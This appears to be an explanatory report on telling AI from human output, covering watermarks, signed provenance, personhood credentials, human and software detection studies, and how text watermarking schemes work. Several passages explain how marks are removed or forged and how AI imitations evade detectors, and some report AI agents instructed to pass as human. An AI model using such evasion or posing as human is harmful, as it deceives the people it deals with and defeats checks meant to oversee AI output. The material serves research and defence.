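# Can People Be Reliably Told Whether They Are Dealing with an AI or a Human?

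## What would make an "AI" or "human" signal believable?

Without help, people are poor at telling whether an AI or a human is behind a text, picture, video, phone call or online account. Companies, standards bodies and governments have responded with signals, meaning anything attached to a piece of content, an account or a conversation that indicates whether it comes from an AI or a human. Some signals are marks that software can read but people usually cannot perceive. Some are visible labels, such as an "AI-generated" tag under a video. Others are signed records of where a photograph came from, or digital credentials showing that an account belongs to a real person.

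Much of the technology behind these signals is older than today's AI. Paper mills were watermarking their sheets in the thirteenth century, according to *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking for AI output. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) traces anonymous digital credentials to the 1980s. Legal requirements are more recent. The EU's AI Act has required marks and labels on much AI output since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission.

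People who receive a message can rarely inspect the system that produced it. Whether they should believe an "AI" or "human" signal on the message depends on things they can't see, such as who attached the signal and how often it is wrong. It also depends on which question they want the signal to answer.

### Three questions that come apart

A person may want to know whether AI made the content, whether they are talking to an AI, or whether the other party is the person they claim to be. An answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others.

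Adler and colleagues describe a man who lost his fluent speech after a medical incident and now talks on the phone through an AI tool that reproduces his voice. A company that filters out AI voices will block him, even though he is human and is who he claims to be. They also describe a network of AI-run accounts that reposts real people's political posts. A check for AI-made content finds nothing there, because humans wrote the posts. A swindler who types his own messages while posing as someone's cousin would pass both that check and a check that he is human.

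EU law requires a label on deepfakes and separately requires that users be told when they are interacting with a chatbot (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

The question "Did AI make this?" also doesn't always have a simple yes-or-no answer. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker who uses an AI tool to alter a trivial detail in a genuine photograph. The tool truthfully records that AI modified the image, and a crude checker then labels a picture of a real event "AI". Knowing whether AI was used also doesn't establish whether the content is true, since a human can lie in a signed, unedited video.

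### Marking the AI or certifying the human

One strategy is for providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to build a mark into whatever their systems produce, so that people can treat marked items as AI-made. For this to work well, nearly every provider of a capable system has to take part, the platforms that carry the content must leave the mark intact, and somebody must run a detector, the software that looks for the mark. Where the law requires a visible label, the deployer (the person or organisation using the system) has to add one.

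This requires a lot of cooperation, including from people with a reason to refuse. Open-weight models are the clearest difficulty because anyone can download, run and alter them. Adler and colleagues point out that users can delete the watermarking function from the code of some of these models, and they expect that nobody will be able to enforce marking across all models. By the Commission's count, about 190 companies and organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling by the end of July 2026, but that number doesn't show what share of AI output carries a mark.

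The other strategy is to certify humans, so honest people have to prove that they are human. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and grants a personhood credential, which the holder can show to a website without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues base the idea on two things AI systems cannot do: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography. The strategy doesn't need AI developers to cooperate, but it does need issuers, websites and a large number of ordinary people to take part.

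Content can be certified too. A camera can sign each photograph as it takes it, which lets a news agency vouch for real pictures instead of hunting for fake ones. Young and colleagues expect effort to shift toward certification as synthetic media come to outnumber authentic media. They also note that this could hurt a bystander who films an atrocity on a phone without the signing feature, because audiences may have learned to distrust unsigned footage even when it is authentic. A credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the same person wrote the post, because the holder can paste in a chatbot's text or hand the account to a bot.

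Adler and colleagues regard the two strategies as complements, which seems right, since marks bear mostly on content and credentials mostly on accounts.

### Keys, signatures and errors

Both strategies depend on keys, which are long numbers that their owners keep secret. In a typical watermark, the AI system uses the key to nudge its choices of words, pixels or sounds into a pattern, and a detector with the matching key tests for that pattern. The output looks ordinary to anyone without the key. In many schemes, however, the key used to detect the watermark can also be used to add it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) warns that if the owner publishes that key so that everyone can check for the watermark, anyone can add it to any content, and an attacker could spread so much watermarked human writing that nobody trusts the detector.

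Digital signatures avoid this by using two linked keys. The signer's software reduces the file to a short number, called a hash, and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the signer's public key to check that the signature matches the file, but the public key doesn't help them make a new signature. The check fails if even one bit of the file has changed.

The signature is normally stored in metadata, which is information kept in the file alongside the picture or sound. Signed metadata about a file's origin and edits is called a provenance record. The main open standard for these records is Content Credentials, maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature makes changes to the record detectable, but someone can still remove the whole record, and a screenshot copies the picture without it.

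A detector makes a false positive when it flags something unmarked or human-made, and a false negative when it misses something that carries a mark. Zhao and colleagues require that, for any fixed piece of content, the probability of a false positive over the random choice of key stay below a stated limit. This is stricter than limiting the average rate, because a detector with a low average might still repeatedly flag one kind of writing, and the people who write that way would bear all the errors.

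Unlike mistakes, removal and forgery are deliberate. Removal strips the signal from AI output. Forgery puts a valid-looking signal on something that should not have it, which can make a real photograph pass as AI-made or, where the signal certifies cameras or people, make a fake pass as real. Zhao and colleagues observe that a low false positive rate does not protect against forgery, because the rate covers only content produced without knowledge of the key, not content from an attacker who is trying to trigger the detector.

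A watermark that survives small edits can be exploited for forgery. An attacker can ask a model for something harmless, change a few words to make it vile, and present the result as the provider's work with the mark intact. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a mark that survives edits cannot also be unforgeable in the strict sense, where only the model's verbatim output counts. They propose using two tests on the same content, a tolerant one to check whether AI was involved and an exact one to hold a particular model responsible. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) instead loosens the definition, so that a text should pass if and only if it is close to something the model produced. That is a reasonable repair, but adding one "not" can reverse a text's meaning while leaving it very close to the original.

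### Whose word the reader takes

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed a particular file. To identify the signer, the reader needs a register that links keys to organisations, and must trust whoever maintains it. Content Credentials use a trust list for this. Young and colleagues consider an attacker who steals a valid signing certificate from a device and uses it to sign an AI image as a camera photograph. A checker will accept the image until someone reports the theft and the list changes. Personhood credentials require similar trust in the issuer, because a careless or corrupt issuer could certify people who do not exist.

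People who check for a watermark usually have to rely on the company that holds the detector. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that politicians had shared five images that Google's detector flagged as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. An ordinary user who had checked one of those images would have had a company's verdict and a politician's denial, and no way to test either.

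Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, call private detection a "trust bottleneck" because outsiders cannot audit it, but note that a public detector lets a forger keep adjusting an image until it passes. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, found no existing image watermark that anyone could check, that nobody could forge and that survived everyday handling. They proved that one could be built from suitable components, but found that a necessary component was missing: software that reliably recognises two versions of the same picture and that attackers cannot trick into matching different pictures.

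Ko and Kim's proposal, from October 2026, combines a watermark with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the producer used a secret key correctly without revealing the key. Anyone can verify the proof, but the full check covers only the exact pixels, so a recompressed copy needs a new proof or must rely on the weaker watermark score. The person checking must also already know which producer's claim to test against, which still requires some trust in a register.

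In a TIME opinion piece, *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) fears that these tools will create false confidence in whatever they mark as genuine. We can partly calculate how much confidence a result deserves.

### What a found mark and a missing mark are worth

Suppose AI made 500 of 1,000 posts, so a post picked at random has a 50% chance of being AI-made before any check. A detector then finds a mark in 240 of the AI posts and wrongly flags 5 of the 500 human posts.

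The detector flags 245 posts, of which 240 are AI-made, so a found mark raises the chance that a post is AI-made to 240/245, or about 98%. Of the 755 posts it doesn't flag, 260 are AI-made, so a missing mark lowers that chance only to 260/755, or about 34%. A reader who takes a missing mark to mean "human" will be wrong about one time in three.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. A mark is 48 times as likely to be found on an AI post (48%) as on a human one (1%), so finding one turns even odds that a post is AI into 48 to 1. Finding no mark has a probability of 52% on an AI post and 99% on a human one, so it only roughly halves the odds.

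Finding more of the AI posts hardly changes the value of a found mark. It transforms the value of a missing one:

| AI posts with a detectable mark, out of 500 | Chance of AI if a mark is found | Chance of AI if no mark is found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 48% |
| 240 | 98% | 34% |
| 400 | 99% | 17% |
| 475 | 99% | 5% |
| 495 | 99% | 1% |

The 240 can fall short of 500 for several reasons. Perhaps providers marked only 300 posts, and cropping or rewording removed the mark from 60 of those, or a weak detector missed it.

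A flag is also less reliable when AI posts are rare. If AI made only 100 of 10,000 posts, the same detector would find 48 marked AI posts and wrongly flag 99 human ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be mistakes. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) says that a platform system checking millions of items needs an extremely low false positive rate.

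All these figures assume that nobody forges or removes the mark. If forgers put it on 60 of the human posts in the first example, the chance that a marked post came from an AI is 240/305, about 79%. The 34% applies to a post picked at random. Readers most want to know what they are dealing with when it is a fraudster, but if the fraudster always strips the mark, they learn practically nothing from its absence.

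### Six tests

The arithmetic and the attacks together suggest six things to ask of any signal, whether it marks AI or certifies humans.

- Coverage: what share of AI output carries the mark, or what share of people hold the credential? The meaning of a missing signal hangs on this.
- Survival in ordinary use: does the signal last through compression, cropping, screenshots, translation, or printing and scanning? The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists all of these as typical processing that marks should withstand.
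- Resistance to removal: how much skill and money does it take to destroy the signal on purpose, and does the content still look or read well afterwards?
- Resistance to forgery: can someone without the key, or with a stolen one, produce a signal that passes? Young and colleagues rate signed provenance records as forgery-resistant and watermarks alone as not, while platforms strip the records more easily than the watermarks.
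- Access to checking: can the person who needs the answer get it, free and in one place? In June 2026 fact-checkers still had to upload an image by hand to each AI provider's own system, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Google opened its detector for SynthID, its watermark, worldwide that October, and Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that it would "soon" cover Apple's models as well.
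- Privacy: what does using the signal give away? Someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to upload the record to find out. The EU code tells signatories to delete submitted content as soon as the check is done. For personhood credentials the demand is that uses be unlinkable, so that neither websites nor the issuer, even working together, can connect a person's visits to one another.

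## Can people or software tell AI from humans without marks?

Marks and credentials would matter less if people could recognise AI from how it writes, sounds or looks. Most people can't do this reliably, although in a 2026 test people could still recognise AI agents in live video calls. Software is far better than people at detecting AI in ordinary prose, but it does worse when someone has disguised the prose.

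### Text conversations

The usual experiment is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then guesses which one is the person. Judges who can't tell the two apart will be right about half the time.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%, when the models were told to play an introverted young person who uses slang. When told only to seem human, the models scored 36% and 38%, respectively. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, which shows that the judges could spot a weak imitation.

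Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. Judges mistook the newer GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games. Neither age, nor knowledge of language models, nor frequent chatbot use predicted who judged well. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. The few who typed nonsense or told their conversation partner to ignore its instructions were right more often, though they may have been better judges anyway.

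In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text than English and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. In May 2026 they had 36 people question ChatGPT 5.2 and another Finnish speaker. Seventeen judges picked the human, 16 picked the model and three were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and the model wrote it well. The results show no sign that judges could tell the difference, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability.

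Knowing the person may not help much either. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and asked 20 of the author's friends and colleagues to tell the system and the author apart in a text chat. Thirteen chose correctly. With so few rounds, that result could reflect guessing or a fairly good ability to recognise a friend.

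### Recorded voices, faces and video

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. People did best on audio, at 62%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found an accuracy of 56.1% across 36 studies of still faces. These averages mix crude fakes with good ones, so they are a poor guide to how well people would detect any particular fake.

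In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial ElevenLabs service, using only two short recordings of each. They asked 300 listeners whether single clips were real. The listeners were right about 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones. Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, they said "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two different people whose voices were similar, so the clones had captured something specific to each speaker. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that people did even worse in simulated scam calls, with accuracy below chance across 16 clips.

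People also mistake real speech for fake. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game and compared them with results from a similar game in 2021. Players identified 71% of the fakes, compared with 73% in 2021, but accepted only 64% of the real recordings, down from 73%. Müller and Choong read this as growing distrust of real speech. Different recordings may explain some of the fall, since two of the three collections that supplied the real clips appeared after 2021.

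A listener's judgment is weak evidence that a voice is fake. Players labeled 71% of fake clips as fake, but also 36% of real ones, so hearing a voice as fake only about doubles the odds that it is. If one call in 100 uses a fake voice, a call that sounds fake to such a listener has only about a 2% chance of being fake. By comparison, the watermark in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 48.

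Results for video vary more. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people judged 76% of clips correctly. They misjudged more of the deepfakes than the real videos, but were equally confident about both. In a test of *Avatar V* (2026), a model that generates videos of people talking, annotators saw a real recording beside its generated counterpart and picked the real one 77.8% of the time. Viewers normally face a harder task because they have nothing to compare the video with.

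Practice helps a little. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reports that 110 people improved their accuracy from 63% to 68% on one set of videos when they judged again with corrective feedback, and that their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points. Müller and Choong's players, who saw the answer after every clip, gained about four points and stopped improving after about 20 rounds. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech, but the listeners still couldn't tell it from real speech.

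### Live conversation

AI has had more trouble passing as human in spoken conversation. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and played the recordings to 397 listeners. The listeners judged the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, and judged real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly breathed.

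Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 people on live video calls with AI agents that had been told to pass as human, without warning the participants. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1% said they never had. The 80.5% figure probably overstates their ability to tell, because the question itself revealed that the other party was an AI, and nobody recorded what participants believed during the call. There were also no human callers they could have mistaken for AI. Still, the agents took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between people talking face to face.

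Faster systems will remove that clue. A fraudster can also avoid it today by speaking himself and using voice-conversion software to change how he sounds. The reassuring results for live AI agents don't cover that case.

### Readers who can spot AI prose

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine annotators to read English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them AI-written. The four annotators who didn't use language models for writing were confident in their judgements but performed close to chance, flagging 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written.

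The other five regularly used models for writing or editing. On the same articles, they caught 93% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. By majority vote, they misjudged one of 300 articles across five experiments, including experiments where a model had paraphrased the text or tried to make it sound human. They noticed formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and words that models overuse. The inexperienced readers looked for fancy vocabulary and a neutral tone, which many human writers also use.

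Heavy users in general may not have this skill. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, all native English speakers. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, the newest model in the test, and none after the model had disguised its style. Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot users judged no better than others, which is compatible with this because chats consist of short messages and editing AI prose is a more specific habit than using a chatbot.

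It is unclear whether such readers can still do this with 2026 models. Software still recognises those models' default prose almost every time, so the prose must contain some regular patterns, but people may not be able to see them.

### How software judges style

A style detector estimates whether a text resembles AI writing more than human writing. The only way to learn its error rate is to test it on texts of known origin, whereas a watermark's designer can calculate how often unmarked text would match the watermark's pattern by chance. But a style detector doesn't need the AI provider's cooperation, and it can work on the output of open-weight models.

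One method measures how predictable the text is. Language models write in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The detector runs the text through a language model and notes the probability p that the model gave each token in light of the tokens before it. For N tokens, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a language model assigns every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. AI text tends to score low because models favour likely words. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the commercial detector GPTZero uses both perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies through the text. A human who writes plainly and evenly can also score low on both.

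The other method is to train a classifier on many human and AI texts so that it learns which features separate them. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way. Its makers, Emi and Spero (2024), look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, generate matching AI texts, and retrain it on both so that it learns to separate the hardest cases.

### How often style detectors are wrong

Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors that were available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 established authors had published before 2022. The AI texts came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote once from a basic prompt and once when given five passages by an author whose style it had to imitate.

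| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, basic prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

AI models needed only a few samples of someone's writing to produce imitations that could evade detection. This worked best in science, where the detector Pangram missed a quarter of all imitations and nearly half of those by Gemini.

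The evidence on edited or short texts is older, because Epoch AI did not test them. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram caught 90% of articles that o1-pro had written and then disguised, while GPTZero caught 47% and Binoculars, a free detector, caught 7%. Simple paraphrasing did not stop either commercial tool, Pangram or GPTZero, from detecting GPT-4o's articles. Each figure is based on only 30 AI articles.

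*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on about 2,000 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on AI versions of them. Pangram's error rates stayed mostly below 1% even on short texts, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, while GPTZero and Originality.ai had trouble with very short ones. The fourth detector, an open-source tool, wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text as AI.

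Chat is harder to classify than articles. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiment. GPTZero identified the human conversation in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. But it classified only 77% of single conversations correctly, and in real life people usually have only one conversation to judge. Claude Opus 4.6, a general language model, got 96% of pairs right when the AI had no persona and 59% when it did. GPTZero stayed accurate when the AI had a persona but did badly on ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s whose text is statistically very different from a modern model's.

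### False accusations

A student can lose a degree, or a freelancer a client, because of a false positive. Zero errors in 495 passages is a good result, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a university that checked 20,000 honestly written essays would flag about 120. The established authors in Epoch AI's sample are also not much like students, and their published work may have been in the detectors' training data.

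Early detectors were much less accurate, especially on essays by non-native English writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors available in 2023 on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as AI. This was probably because they treated low perplexity as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller, more predictable vocabulary. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native writers. This shows that the bias is avoidable, but these detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of essay, so each commercial tool still needs its own check.

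Even a correct flag may not prove wrongdoing. Jabarian and Imas point out that permitted uses of AI, such as correcting grammar, can be hard to distinguish from prohibited ones. A second-language writer who had a chatbot polish an essay could be correctly flagged and still have done the thinking. Drafts and a conversation about the essay would be better evidence.

### Why CAPTCHAs stopped working

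Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, automatic tests meant to admit people and stop software. The visitor types out distorted letters or clicks every square that contains a traffic light. A CAPTCHA needs a task that nearly all people can do, that software can't do, and that a computer can grade. Image recognition software can now do these tasks. Making the puzzles harder doesn't solve the problem, because harder puzzles also shut out people, starting with those who have poor sight or hearing.

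Software could solve CAPTCHAs as well as people could before today's AI agents existed. Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles. Their accuracy ranged from about 50% to 85% depending on the type of puzzle, while published bots scored between 85% and 100%, usually in less time. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, used an ordinary object-recognition model to solve every Google image puzzle they attempted. An attacker without such software can pay people to solve the puzzles.

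Plesner and colleagues also found that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide whom to let through. A person who blocks tracking may therefore look more like a bot than a bot with a convincing history does. Personhood credentials are one proposed replacement.

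## How does a text watermark work, and how often is it found?

A text watermark is a pattern that the provider deliberately puts into the words, unlike the habits that style detectors look for. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark at least some of their models' text. A detector can usually find the watermark in long, unedited prose, but it does much worse on short passages, mathematics, code and reworked text. In OpenAI's own tests, changing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate to 17%.

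### How a key can stand in for chance

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and separate software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60%, "overcast" 30% and "dull" 10%. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "grey" if the number is below 0.6, "overcast" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "dull" if it is higher.

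A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely words, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) notes in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* that this makes the prose too predictable and likely to get stuck, so some randomness improves the writing.

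The random numbers are normally discarded, but watermarking software computes them from a secret key and the last few tokens, using a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. The same key and preceding tokens always give the same numbers, so someone with the key can recompute them for each position in a finished text and test whether the words fit them better than expected by chance. The test doesn't require the prompt.

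Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew pi and saw the full list of moves could work out where the moves came from.

### Aaronson's method

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working at OpenAI, proposed a watermark of this kind in 2022. For every token that the model might write next, the software computes a number r between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding tokens. It then writes the token with the largest value of

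r^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave that token.

If r is 0.5 for "grey", 0.8 for "overcast" and 0.3 for "dull", the formula gives 0.32 for "grey", 0.48 for "overcast" and about 0.000006 for "dull". The software therefore writes "overcast". It can choose an unlikely word only if that word's r is very close to 1.

This rule preserves the model's probabilities exactly. Over all possible random numbers, "grey" still wins 60% of the time. A token's score falls below some value x whenever its r falls below x^p, which happens with probability x^p. The probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1 − p, so their scores all fall below x with probability x^(1−p). The token's chance of having the largest score is therefore

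∫₀¹ p·x^(p−1) · x^(1−p) dx = p

To test a text, the detector recomputes r for each token in it and adds up −ln(1 − r), which is small when r is low and grows quickly as r approaches 1. In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the terms average 1 and a text of 200 tokens scores about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high r. If the model always had two equally likely words to choose from, the terms would average 1.5 and the text would score about 300, seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

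A drawback of this method is that a model may give the same answer when asked the same question twice, because the key and the preceding tokens determine every choice. In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral uses Aaronson's rule in another mathematical form and spreads the choices over several sets of keys, which restores most of the variety. In Mistral's tests, the detector found 91% to 95% of watermarked texts, with a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

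### Green lists

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, using the key and the previous token. The software then raises the model's raw scores for all green tokens by a fixed amount, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws a token in the ordinary way. Because the split depends on the previous token, a word that is green in one place may be red in another.

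Adding 2 to the raw scores of green tokens multiplies their odds relative to red tokens by about 7.4. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. Unlike Aaronson's rule, this changes what the model is likely to write.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce. If a share g of the vocabulary is green and a text of n tokens contains G green ones, the score is

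z = (G − g·n) / √(n·g·(1 − g))

which is the number of standard deviations above the chance level. In an example by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, an unmarked passage of 56 tokens scored 0.31, and a marked one of only 36 tokens scored 7.4. An unmarked text would reach 7.4 by luck about six times in 100 trillion.

A detector has to count a repeated phrase only once. The phrase gets the same colours each time it appears, so counting every copy could make a human refrain look like a watermark.

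### The SynthID-Text tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same token can be drawn more than once. For each round, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every token a 0 or a 1. The candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The model outputs the token that wins the final round.

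In a tournament with four entrants, the draw might produce "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "dull". Suppose the key gives "overcast" a 1 in the opening round and the other words a 0. "Overcast" beats the first "grey", and the second "grey" beats "dull" on a coin toss. If "overcast" has another 1 in the final while "grey" has a 0, the model writes "overcast". The detector later recomputes the word's digits and finds a 1 for both rounds. Words in unmarked text have a 1 about half the time, so an average well above one half across a long text suggests that it is watermarked.

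With 30 rounds, the software would need more than a billion candidates for every word, so it instead calculates how each round changes the probabilities.

Matches between two candidates preserve the model's probabilities for each token, because both candidates come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to win when the key's digits are unknown. Matches among three or more candidates leave a stronger mark but shift the probabilities toward some words, as a green list does.

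### Why facts and code carry little signal

All these methods need the model to have a real choice between words. In Anthropic's example, "Mathematica" is the only word that fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". In a SynthID-Text tournament, nearly every candidate would be "Mathematica", so it would win regardless of its digits. Under Aaronson's rule, a word with a probability of 100% adds an average of 1 to the detector's total, the same as an unmarked word. With a green list, a word to which the model gives a 99% probability still has a probability of about 93% when it is red and its only rival is green.

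That protects accuracy, but it leaves little evidence in some kinds of text. Changing one symbol often breaks a program, and Anthropic expects Claude's watermark to survive in code mainly where a choice is arbitrary, such as in comments. A list of dates or a worked equation has the same problem. A teacher checking whether a pupil used AI will get less help from a watermark in mathematics than in an English essay.

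The person running the model can also remove the choice between words by setting the temperature to 0. The software then always takes the most likely word, leaving no random draw for the key to replace. For six older models, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or two settings that limit the pool of candidate words.

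### What editing does: an example

The following numbers illustrate a green-list watermark. They don't describe any company's system.

If a text has 200 tokens and the lists make half the vocabulary green, chance alone would give an average of 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. A text with 125 green tokens has 25 more than expected, so its z-score is 25/7.07, or about 3.5. About one in 5,000 unmarked texts would score that high. For a false positive rate of 1%, the detection threshold is a z-score of 2.33.

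If someone then replaces a random quarter of the tokens, the new ones are green only half the time, so they add nothing to the excess. The edits can also affect tokens that weren't replaced. If the previous token determines the green list, changing it gives the next token a different list. A token is certain to keep its original colour only if both it and the one before it are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. If the previous four tokens determine the list, five tokens in a row must be unchanged, and the probability falls to 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%.

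| Previous tokens that determine the green list | Excess that survives | Average z after editing | Chance that the detector still finds the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the list never changes) | 75% | 2.7 | About 2 in 3 |
| One | 56% | 2.0 | About 1 in 3 |
| Four | 24% | 0.8 | About 1 in 16 |

A designer might therefore want a list that never changes, but an outsider with enough text could work out that list from the words the model overused, then use it to remove or forge the mark. Longer contexts make the list harder to work out, but they also make the mark more fragile.

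How the edits are arranged matters as much as how many there are. Swapping every fourth word weakens the watermark far more than cutting a paragraph does. If someone deletes one block of 50 tokens instead of changing 50 scattered ones, the text still has a z-score of about 3.1, and the detector finds the watermark easily.

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text because the excess of green words grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. At the same rate of green words, an unedited text of 400 tokens would have a z of 5.0, and one of 50 tokens would have a z of 1.8 and go undetected. Adding unmarked text lowers z. If someone puts the marked 200-token passage into a human essay of 1,800 tokens, the excess is still 25 but the standard deviation for the whole document is 22.4, so z falls to 1.1. A detector can search for shorter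 marked stretches, but each extra stretch it tests is another chance of a false positive, so it needs a stricter threshold.

A watermark can still be detected after heavy editing if the text is long enough. In tests reported in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, people thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, and the detector still found the mark after 800 tokens (about 600 words) on average, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrasers tend to leave fragments of the original wording, and the evidence from those fragments adds up. Few emails or posts are that long.

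### From an unreleased tool to ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI had a working text watermark for about two years before the *Wall Street Journal* revealed it in August 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) highlighted the newspaper's account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

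OpenAI then confirmed that the tool existed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), OpenAI said the tool worked well despite small changes such as paraphrasing. It failed when someone translated the text, had another model rewrite it, or inserted a special character between words and then deleted it. OpenAI called such evasion "trivial" and worried that the tool could be unfair to some groups, including non-native English speakers.

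Google was the first company to adopt a text watermark, and it uses SynthID-Text to mark text from the Gemini app and website. Its 2024 *Nature* paper included a live trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Google also released the code, so other developers can add the same kind of watermark with their own keys.

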